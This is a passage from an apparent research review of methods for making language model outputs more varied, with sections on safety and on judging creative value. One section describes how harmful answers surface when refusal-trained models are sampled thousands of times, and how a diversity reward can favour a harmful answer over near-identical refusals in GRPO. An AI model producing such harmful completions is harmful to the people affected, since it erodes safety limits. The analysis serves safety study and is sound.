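| Starting model | 0.132 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

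When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades. The starting model gave about 18, and String Seed of Thought, the prompting method that uses random text, gave about 16.

Another request was for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The starting model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, but four of the titles contained "night", and one of those, the crime novel *The Night Fire*, probably doesn't appear often in such lists.

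More than four fifths of the gain in accuracy came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, while scores on MMLU and IFEval fell slightly. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledge.

Quality also fell on some creative tasks. When the model proposed scientific hypotheses, the mean distance rose from 0.144 to 0.547 and the quality score fell from 4.03 to 3.80. When it proposed future research papers, quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96 with hardly any gain in diversity.

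### Does the switch work?

The best evidence that MoDA's roles act as a switch comes from a failed version trained with a reward for diversity alone. Its average accuracy was 10.7% with roles on and 61.1% with roles off, close to the starting model's 62.9%. Training had therefore mostly damaged the answers given in a role.

With roles on, the full method did much better, reaching 71.6% accuracy, only 1.6 points lower than with roles off. But the table with this comparison lists a mean distance of 0.257 for MoDA, not the 0.482 in the main results, so the more diverse version might lose more than 1.6 points.

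Having a role at all seems to matter more than the number of roles. A version trained with only "You are Role 1" had a mean distance of 0.239, nearly as high as the 0.257 for six roles in the same comparison. Adding roles to the starting model's prompt without training gave 0.145. The role may work mainly as a signal to vary the output, with little specialisation among the six.

Turning the roles off does not exactly restore the starting model, because training changed the weights that both settings share. *Forty Shades of Blue* measured accuracy with the roles off but diversity only with them on. To show that the model is predictable with the roles off, the team would also need to measure how much its answers to the same prompt vary in that setting.

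### Creative passages within an answer

With CreativeInstruct, the model itself controls when to switch between inventive and predictable writing within an answer. To make the training data, Sahu and colleagues combined a base model with its post-trained version. The base model supplied the next token where it was uncertain, and the post-trained model supplied punctuation and the more predictable tokens. A program then put one special marker at the start of each passage from the base model and another at the end.

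The team fine-tuned the post-trained model on 12,000 of these marked answers, three for each of 4,000 writing prompts. The new model places the markers itself, so it can write without the base model.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the Vendi score of stories rose from 2.9 to 4.7. Among stories for the same prompt, the share of proper nouns that were distinct rose from 18% to 37%. The average writing-quality score from a reward model rose from 5.9 to 6.6 out of 10, but an LLM judge's score for relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. Relevance fell for all five models tested, so the extra variety came with some loss of control.

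Training on the same kind of text without the markers usually gave less variety and lower quality. With Qwen2.5 7B, for example, relevance was 2.76 without the markers and 3.84 with them. The markers may help the model separate the two styles of writing.

People clearly preferred CreativeInstruct for creativity, but its 57.4% win rate for diversity was not statistically significant. The three annotators agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those judgements out.

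CreativeInstruct's benefit for later reinforcement learning is also less certain than the final scores suggest. The model trained with it already led by five points on MATH before reinforcement learning, which then added 3.5 points to both models. Problems from the AMC mathematics competitions give better evidence of a benefit, because reinforcement learning raised accuracy on them by 5.0 points after CreativeInstruct and by only 0.6 points without it.

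### Sampling from a requested distribution

The request can also specify how much variation the user wants. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to give random numbers from named distributions. One version of the training gives the model a target probability for every token. Suppose the user requests a whole number from 1 to 12, with each equally likely, and the model writes one digit per token. Four of the twelve numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12. After a "1", the model should stop or write 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. The loss is the KL divergence between these targets and the model's probabilities. A simpler version trains the model on random draws from the distribution.

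The error fell by a median factor of between two and four on distributions and settings left out of training. A random number generator could meet such requests exactly and with less computation, so the more useful result is that the training also affected requests where nobody can list every valid answer, such as naming a random city or animal. The team made each of these requests 100 times. The share of different answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B. It rose significantly for eight of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

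More variety was not always useful. The share of different answers from GPT-OSS-20B rose from 36% to 73%, but its score on NoveltyBench, which measures both quality and variety, fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The models also got worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

Most models still predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which is evidence against a general flattening of their probabilities. But the tests of general ability used only the most probable token at each step, so they would not detect that a wrong birth date had become more likely if it was still less likely than the right one.

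### When context stops steering the model

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that post-training can make a model less responsive to a prompt meant to switch its behavior. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where both answers were reasonable but reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, then told each copy to answer from the other side.

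The models soon took the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. As supervised fine-tuning continued, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to. The same happened with DPO and reinforcement learning, and on topics left out of training. The models usually could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Some could still argue in their own words for a side they no longer chose in multiple-choice questions, but this ability also declined with more training.

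The loss was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to viewpoints. Steering then succeeded on over 90% of new questions, up from almost none, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Part of the recovery may have come from the matching questions being worded much like the steering instructions. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the results show a risk in post-training rather than how steerable current chatbots are.

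For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose how often each view should appear. The optimum under their objective is

p*(view) ∝ p_RL(view)^(1 − a) × q(view)^a,

where p_RL gives the shares of views after ordinary reinforcement learning, q gives the developer's target shares, and a, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the correction. If ordinary training gives two views 95% and 5% of answers, the target is an even split and a is 0.5, the result is 81% and 19%. The mix of answers within each view does not change.

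In practice, the method measures the shares across all relevant prompts together. In two preliminary tests, it moved the mix closer to the target while another reward pushed the model towards one side of a different value. But a model could meet the overall target by always taking one side on voting and the other side on taxes, so someone who asked about voting would still see only one view.

### Many requirements at once

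Users also control a model by listing requirements, and each requirement leaves fewer acceptable answers. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) gave 7-billion-parameter models a basic story and asked them to revise it to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. Across that range, the chance of meeting each requirement fell by about 35% for Llama 2 and 20% for Gemma. As the number rose from 7 to 23, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent but met a 25% smaller share of the requirements.

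To measure both at once, the team multiplied coherence by the share of requirements met:

| Version of OLMo 7B | 7 requirements | 39 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| After preference training as well | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Preference training helped much less with the longer list of requirements. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that it teaches a model to select good stories like those in its training data, and that few such stories fit 39 requirements. The same pattern could appear if models have trouble keeping track of a long list. The small remaining advantage may come partly from length, because the preference-trained model often exceeded the 500-word limit. Diversity changed little for most models.

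*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that performance fell twice as fast on requirements about structure and ordering as on requirements about word choice. One mistake can break several requirements. For example, a story with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that depends on the count.

*LIFT* (2026) reports that when the number of requirements per section stays the same, requirements elsewhere in a document affect frontier models only mildly, while smaller models continue to get worse. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. A long brief for a creative task may therefore work better if it groups requirements by section and repeats the essential ones at the end.

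### Who chooses the setting?

A switch lets a model vary its answers more on some requests than on others, but the trade-off between variety and quality remains when someone asks for variety. When MoDA's model reasoned before answering, turning roles on raised its mean distance on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800 and lowered its quality score from 4.90 to 3.39.

The methods also differ in who makes the choice. With MoDA, the user or the application turns the roles on. With CreativeInstruct the model chooses, and with a target mix of views the developer does. Jain and colleagues rely on the model to classify each request. Commercial models did this correctly about 85% of the time, and open-weight models about half the time. Users can choose wrongly too. Someone who asks who invented the telephone may expect one name and turn variety off, although the answer is disputed.

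A single answer may also need more than one setting. MoDA applies a role to the whole answer, so in advice about chronic pain it can't use one setting for the doses and another for the range of treatments. CreativeInstruct can change settings within an answer, but Sahu and colleagues tested it on stories and mathematics, not on answers that mix fixed facts with open choices.

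## Does rewarding variety weaken safety?

A model's style can vary between answers, but its safe behaviour should be consistent. A chatbot that refuses to help with a serious crime 999 times out of 1,000 still helps once. Training for variety makes a model more likely to give answers it used to give rarely, and some of those may be harmful.

Drawing many answers raises the risk even without further training. If each answer has a chance h of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance that n answers include at least one harmful one is

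1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the chance for 64 answers is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%.

Some prompts are riskier than others, which makes harmful answers cluster. One answer in 1,000 is harmful on average in every row of this table:

| How the risk is spread | Chance of harm in 1 answer | Chance of harm in 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
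| One prompt in 100 has a risk of 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| One prompt in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Answers can also depend on one another directly, as when a model writes a list. If each of 64 answers has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 0.1% when all are copies of the first and 6.2% when they are independent. It is at most 6.4%, which happens when the model never puts two harmful answers in the same list. Making answers differ from one another therefore adds almost nothing to the risk for independent answers. The risk grows much more if training for variety makes each answer more likely to be harmful. If each answer's chance rises to 1%, the chance for 64 independent answers is 47%.

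### Harm in rarely sampled answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often rare answers are harmful. The team gave five models the same 313 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark, none of which used tricks to get around safety training. They collected one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and a judge model scored every answer for harm.

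| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The risk varied greatly between requests. Olmo 3 gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests in 10,000 samples each. If every request had carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 per sample, nearly all of them would have produced at least one harmful answer.

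With so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report harm in 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the higher figures for other models, unless the judge wrongly flags those models' refusals more often.

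Tests with few samples can miss this kind of risk, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found by repeating each prompt 100 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. But an estimate can settle at the wrong value, because if each answer to a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, 50 samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

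### What a diversity reward does to refusals

None of those five models was trained for diversity. A diversity reward could make the problem worse, because refusals tend to resemble one another and a harmful answer differs from them. Suppose a group of six answers to a harmful training prompt contains five near-identical refusals and one answer that helps. If all six have equal quality scores, the harmful answer gets the largest reward. GRPO then gives it an advantage of 2.24 and each refusal an advantage of −0.45.

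A quality gate can reverse this. If the harmful answer fails the gate and the refusals pass, only the refusals get a diversity bonus. Even a tiny bonus makes the harmful answer's advantage −2.24 and each refusal's 0.45, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Whether rewarding variety weakens safety therefore depends on how the reward model scores harmful answers. MoDA, the method that uses numbered roles, sets its gate from the scores of the starting model's own answers. Even if the starting model always refuses, a harmful answer can pass the gate if the reward model scores it as highly as the refusals. A developer could avoid this by giving no diversity bonus to any answer that a separate harm classifier rejects.

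### Safety tests of models trained for variety

There is little direct evidence on whether diversity training weakens safety. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests MoDA on 11 sets of tasks, none of which measures refusal or harm. It tests DivPO and DARLING on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether those methods affect safety either. The paper does list unsafe outputs among the risks of more varied answers, especially in medicine and law, and suggests adding safeguards for such subjects.

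Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did test safety. Their Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss replaces the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the next token in a training example. The new loss is

−g(p) × T × log p_T,

where p_T is the probability recalculated at a temperature T below 1. Lowering the temperature makes the model's favourite token look more certain, so training stops pushing before the model becomes overconfident. The weight g gives more influence to tokens that the model finds unlikely:

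g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

When γ is 2, a token with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.03 and one with a probability of 10% has a weight of 1.22. Rare patterns in the data therefore affect training much more than usual.

TOFU increased variety considerably. On a set of short writing tasks, a measure of word overlap between Qwen3 8B's answers was 44.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.1 after TOFU. An LLM judge's quality score hardly changed (4.1 and 4.0 out of 5).

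Klypa and Cherednichenko tested safety by measuring how often models failed to refuse harmful requests from two sets, Malicious Instruct and HarmBench. Qwen3 and Phi-4, which already had safety training, did not fail more often with TOFU. The other models had weak safeguards or none, and already complied so often that the test could hardly show further damage.

The result is encouraging, but TOFU changes how a model imitates examples and does not reward novelty. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning also can't reveal harm that both kinds of training cause. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling slightly lowered refusal rates, but that method changes the prompt, not the training, so the finding doesn't show whether training a model with rewards for novelty weakens safety.

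A better test would train the same model with and without a diversity reward and draw many answers from each version to each harmful request. Researchers would need about 23,500 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 harmful answer in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Novelty rewards can help safety testers find a wider range of failures before a model's release.

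Some researchers avoid training for variety partly because it might weaken safety. Tu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) that training for creativity may break a model's safety alignment. Their method, PRISM, leaves the weights unchanged. It searches the web for random nouns, links the results to the user's request in a network of ideas, and adds that network to the prompt.

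A model can still behave differently when its weights are unchanged. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. PRISM's prompts therefore need separate safety tests, because its four main benchmarks measure creativity and the diagnosis of rare diseases, not safety.

### The dangers of sameness

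A lack of variety can also be a safety problem. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that AI safety research should treat this lack as a central concern, because models amplify what is common in their training data and can erase the views and experiences of minorities. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story opened with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman.

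Rios-Sialer adds that alignment training reduces variety without guaranteeing safety. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model malicious in many other situations, even after alignment training. That finding shows that current safety training is fragile, but it isn't evidence that a more varied model would be safer.

Preference training can suppress minority views even when nobody intends it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reinforcement learning from human ratings and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The usual model of preferences gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than B's. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model gives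 A e^4.05, or 58, times as often as B, which is 98% of the time.

Safety training may also make models worse at answering questions about particular cultures. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) calls this a "safety tax". Part of the apparent loss came from labelling errors. A check suggested that 36.5% of the answers labelled as refusals were not refusals. Correcting the labels cut one model's measured tax from 20.5% to 1.9%, but the overall effect across the 26 models remained.

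Similar models may also fail in the same situations. Suppose five models each make a dangerous mistake on 1% of requests:

| Outcome | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model is wrong | 4.9% | 1% |
| All five are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Variety helps when one correct answer is enough to catch a mistake, as when a doctor asks several models to check a prescription. But when someone puts the same dangerous request to several chatbots, variety hurts, because one failure is enough to cause harm.

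Real models lie between these extremes. Different models often give similar answers, but that does not mean they make the same mistakes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives more direct evidence about shared mistakes. Refusal behaviour was stable within each family of models, which the paper attributes mainly to post-training. But models from several developers shared the weakness of protecting some demographic groups less well than others. The paper suggests that safety training data contain too few examples of less prominent kinds of abuse, such as language that targets disabled people. If so, a second model might miss the same abuse as the first.

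### Varied views with fixed limits

People can differ in style, taste and politics and still all refuse to help with a murder. A model could likewise vary its opinions while keeping its limits on harm fixed. Dhingra also separates safety from contexts where variation is useful.

Refusals can vary in wording. When Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to ask for the quickest way to start a forest fire, the answers included a plain refusal, a warning that arson is illegal and an appeal to respect nature. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 15 phrasings of a refusal instead of one stock sentence, each followed by the same reasons. The models then answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Training on the reasons without a refusal statement worked even better.

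Keeping harmful content out while letting opinions vary is harder. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part rewards entropy, and the other keeps the model close to the reference model. Giving entropy a larger weight, a, makes the model's answers more varied:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a),

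where b is the weight on closeness to the reference model. The table applies this formula to three answers that the reference model gives equally often. The first two rewards come from the 60–40 split above, and the third is invented.

| Answer | Reward | Share with a = 0.1 | Share with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 0.405 | 98.3% | 59.9% |
| Minority view | 0 | 1.7% | 40.0% |
| Harmful answer | −6 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

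Raising a to 1 restores the minority view to its 40% share, but it also brings back the harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts. Because a single diversity setting affects minority opinions and dangerous instructions alike, limiting harm requires a separate mechanism.

One option is to put safety first when choosing training pairs. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses such a rule as a baseline. If both answers in a pair are harmless, the more helpful one wins; otherwise, the harmlessness rating decides. A developer could replace helpfulness with novelty, so that an unusual answer would never beat a safer one just for being unusual. The rule still depends on correct safety labels, and it covers only the kinds of request in the training data.

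*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of reward functions to represent disagreement among raters. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, functions with about 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The system can then pick a policy for each request according to these weights. But if 5% of raters prefer a harmful answer, an accurate set of functions will reproduce that preference too. The paper says that safety constraints must coexist with varied outputs, but matching raters' preferences does not provide those constraints.

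Recording disagreement among raters can also make a model safer. Suppose half the raters give an answer +10 because it is helpful and the other half give it −10 because it is dangerous. The average is 0, the same as for a bland answer that everyone scores 0. Distributional preference learning predicts the whole range of scores, so a developer can see that the raters disagree. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this can make a model less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

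Each of these methods provides part of what is needed. TOFU comes closest to a demonstration because Klypa and Cherednichenko measured both variety and harm, but they tested variety in writing tasks rather than in opinions.

### Filters and safety tuning for images

Safety measures could also reduce the variety of harmless images. A filter that blocks unsafe images after generation leaves the model unchanged, but it may wrongly reject unusual images more often than ordinary ones. Suppose 10% of a model's harmless portraits are in an unusual style, and the filter rejects 20% of those and 1% of the rest. The unusual style then makes up 8.2% of the harmless portraits that users see.

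Safety tuning changes the model itself, so it could affect pictures that no filter would block. For example, a model trained to avoid nudity might also draw fewer swimmers or classical statues. Developers can check for this by generating images from the same harmless prompts and starting noise before and after tuning. If the sampler adds no further randomness, any difference between the two sets would come from the tuning.

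## How can creative value be judged?

Programs can't check whether a story is worth reading the way they can check a cap set, so researchers have to ask people or use a score meant to predict what people would think. Psychologists who study human creativity face the same problem and use two main kinds of test, one for finished work and one for the ability to produce ideas.

### Expert consensus and divergent thinking

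The test for finished work is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Several experts in a field rate a set of works independently, without a list of criteria, and the researcher checks how well they agree. The technique assumes that experts' collective judgement is the most valid measure of creativity in their field. But agreement only shows that the experts share a standard, and they could all dislike a new style that later generations admire.

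In divergent-thinking tests, people try to give many answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Test, for example, they list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. The Torrance tests, first published in 1966, were originally scored on fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of categories they cover), originality (how rare they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are). Someone who suggests a doorstop, a paperweight, a bookend and red paint scores 4 for fluency, but only 2 for flexibility if the first three all count as holding something in place.

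Tests of divergent thinking suit language models less well than people. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that fluency means little when a model can easily write long lists. On the ten-noun test that Schapiro and colleagues used, a model could score well by repeating one good list. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) adds that the link between divergent thinking and creativity remains unproven even in people.

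### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches in a test for short stories. Eight writing experts suggested what to look for under each of Torrance's four headings, and the team turned their suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions. Ten other experts then applied the questions to 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and 36 by language models. Three of them read each story without knowing who wrote it. The table shows how often stories passed.

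| Author | All 14 tests | Originality in thought | Originality in form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* writers | 84.7% | 91.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% | 19.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% | 44.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree 70% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. The experts' total scores out of 14 had a correlation of 0.69, so a story's total is more dependable than the verdict on any single question.

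The comparison gave the professionals an advantage. The *New Yorker* had selected their stories from many submissions, and the models worked from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots. The experts also recognised more than 80% of the GPT stories as AI writing, so hiding the authors' names did not make the test fully blind. These results are for models from 2023.

### Newer comparisons with human writing

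Later studies give more mixed results. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models from 2024 wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Both were given 20 samples of each author's work and a description of what should happen in the passage, as part of the same instructions. The team also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages it had to recreate.

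Judges then read pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. The 28 writers also served as expert judges but never assessed their own work. When the models had only the instructions, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of 150 pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage in 62% of 90 pairs. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages in both conditions. They mostly gave reasons such as flow and clarity, while the experts looked at narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how literary devices served the passage as a whole.

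This study is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can write short passages that experts like. It is much weaker evidence of creativity, because the task supplied the content and rewarded imitating an existing style. A passage that could pass for Han Kang's work counts as a success here even though its style is not new.

Ordinary readers also liked AI stories in a Villanova University study. The study had 1,682 readers and six stories, three by human authors and three AI versions of them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers struggled to tell the two kinds apart and often rated the AI versions higher until they learned who had written them. The large number of readers makes the ratings of these six stories precise, but three pairs are too few to support a general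 claim about human and AI fiction.

Labelling a story as human or AI also has an uncertain effect on its ratings. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between average ratings for short fiction labelled as human (4.72), labelled as AI (4.52) or left unlabelled (4.37). With about 250 readers split into three groups, the study could not rule out a penalty of about 0.6 points for the AI label, so it does not contradict the Villanova result.

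Judgments of creative value can also depend on how closely people read. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional and AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. Readers could not reliably identify the AI versions, and they significantly preferred the professional ones only when they read closely. Automatic measures scored the AI versions higher. A quick rating of a short passage may therefore miss qualities that a careful reader would value.

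Very small studies provide only weak evidence. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a professional screenwriter preferred a model's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Someone choosing at random would have a 30% chance of picking the model's script at least 9 times.

### NoveltyBench and CreativityPrism

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare models with automatic benchmarks. NoveltyBench, which appeared in 2025, collects ten answers to each prompt. Its classifier groups answers that are essentially the same, and each group counts as one distinct answer. A second score also takes quality into account:

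utility = Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × qualityᵢ / Σ pⁱ⁻¹,

where newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience setting p is 0.8, so later answers count for less. Suppose a model gives four uses for a brick with qualities of 8, 8, 7 and 7, and the second is a paraphrase of the first. The utility is (8 + 0 + 4.48 + 3.58) / 2.95, or 5.4. If the second answer had been a new idea with a quality of 7, the utility would have been 7.3.

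NoveltyBench compares a model's answers only with one another, so ten different clichés would count as ten distinct answers, even if every other model and most people would have given them too. Its quality scores come from a reward model, which may be biased towards typical text.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures creativity more broadly. It combines eight existing tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and sorts 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. It rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averages within each task before combining tasks, so that a task with several measures doesn't dominate.

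The overall score is the average of quality, novelty and diversity, so high diversity can make up for low quality. Mistral-7B scored higher overall than Qwen2.5-7B (0.423 compared with 0.406), despite a much lower quality score (0.268 compared with 0.374). Multiplying the three scores instead, or requiring a minimum quality score, would reduce this problem. Hou and colleagues recommend choosing the separate scores that fit the purpose.

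They also found that a model's novelty on one task is a poor predictor of its novelty on another. Across the 17 models, surprise in short stories (jumps in meaning between sentences) correlated at −0.25 with the use of unfamiliar techniques in programs. An average of the two therefore does not measure a general ability to be novel.

CreativityPrism leaves out images, scientific discovery and inventive design. Newer models may also have an advantage on measures that reward differences from older text. Some tasks need an LLM judge, so the benchmark's reliability depends on the quality of those judges.

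### When LLM judges and readers disagree

Tutone and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on 200 short stories, 100 from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and the judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The last column of the table shows how well their ratings of the human stories agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

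| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |

People saw little difference in creativity between the two groups of stories, but the judge, Llama, gave every AI story full marks. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias. However, Llama wrote none of the stories, so it was giving higher marks for something AI stories have in common, perhaps their polish.

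People and the judge also seemed to rate creativity by different qualities. People's ratings were associated with novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely associated with elaboration and had no significant relation to surprise.

Noise in the human ratings could explain part of the disagreement, since each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. Suppose any two readers' ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The average of two ratings then has a reliability of 2 × 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.46, and even a judge that scored every story at its true value would have a correlation of only √0.46, or 0.68, with that average. Noise can therefore lower a good judge's correlation with the human ratings, but it is unlikely to reduce it to 0.01.

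Another problem is that some raters probably judged Gemini 3 Pro's prose instead of the human writers', because the model had translated the human stories. The stories were available in both English and Italian, and about 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite preference when they tested a judge on film and story plots. It gave human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI plots 2.02. Plot summaries remove most of the prose style, which may have been why Tutone and colleagues' judge favored AI stories. Lu and colleagues also used human plots written by experts, not forum posts.

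Their judge was less useful elsewhere. It gave the introductions of accepted and rejected research papers almost the same score (2.84 and 2.85). When the team repeated an evaluation three times, the judge was consistent in only 40% of cases.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can now identify AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. A model judge could therefore favour or penalise AI writing even when the author's name is hidden.

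### Better agreement and what explains it

Other studies report better agreement. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the best judge chose the same story as professional screenwriters in 68.3% of 500 pairs. The general models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 60% and 62% of pairs.

These figures are closer to the correlations above than they look. If there are no ties, two sets of ratings with a Kendall correlation of τ put a random pair in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2. The correlation of 0.23 for creativity corresponds to about 62% agreement, similar to that of the two general models. Ties make the conversion rough, but the two studies may not disagree much about overall creativity. For surprise, the correlation of 0.01 corresponds to about 50% agreement, no better than guessing.

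Choosing between two stories can also reveal differences that a rating scale hides. A judge that gives both stories 5 out of 5 doesn't show which it prefers, but in a pairwise test it has to choose. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three people compare 44 pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been made. Their agreement on creativity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, one of the three was the paper's first author, and three people are too few to represent readers in general.

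The choice of raters and genre also affects how much raters agree. The screenwriters judged continuations of a story with a fixed outline and cast, so they could look for consistency and dramatic impact. Tutone and colleagues' raters had varied backgrounds and judged complete stories on different subjects. Shared training and a narrower task probably make agreement easier, but they may also exclude other readers' tastes.

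Language models can look like good or bad judges depending on how they are measured. Chakrabarty and colleagues found correlations close to zero between the judgments of three early models and those of experts on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. CreativityPrism accepted Qwen2.5-72B as a judge for five of the same questions because it passed a test of whether a model can replace one human annotator. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that annotator did. This standard is not very high when experts agree only moderately with one another.

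Agreement rates can also mislead when most answers are the same. Across the 48 stories, experts answered "no" to the question about originality in form 81% of the time. A judge that always answered "no" would match 81% of their verdicts without distinguishing between the stories at all.

Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, instead trained judges to predict individual experts' answers. On five of the Torrance questions, their best judge had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5. But one of their judge's inputs was a score calculated from the expert's written explanation of the answer it had to predict. If the explanation says a story is full of clichés, the answer is almost obvious, and nobody would have such an explanation for a new story.

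### Using a judge as a reward

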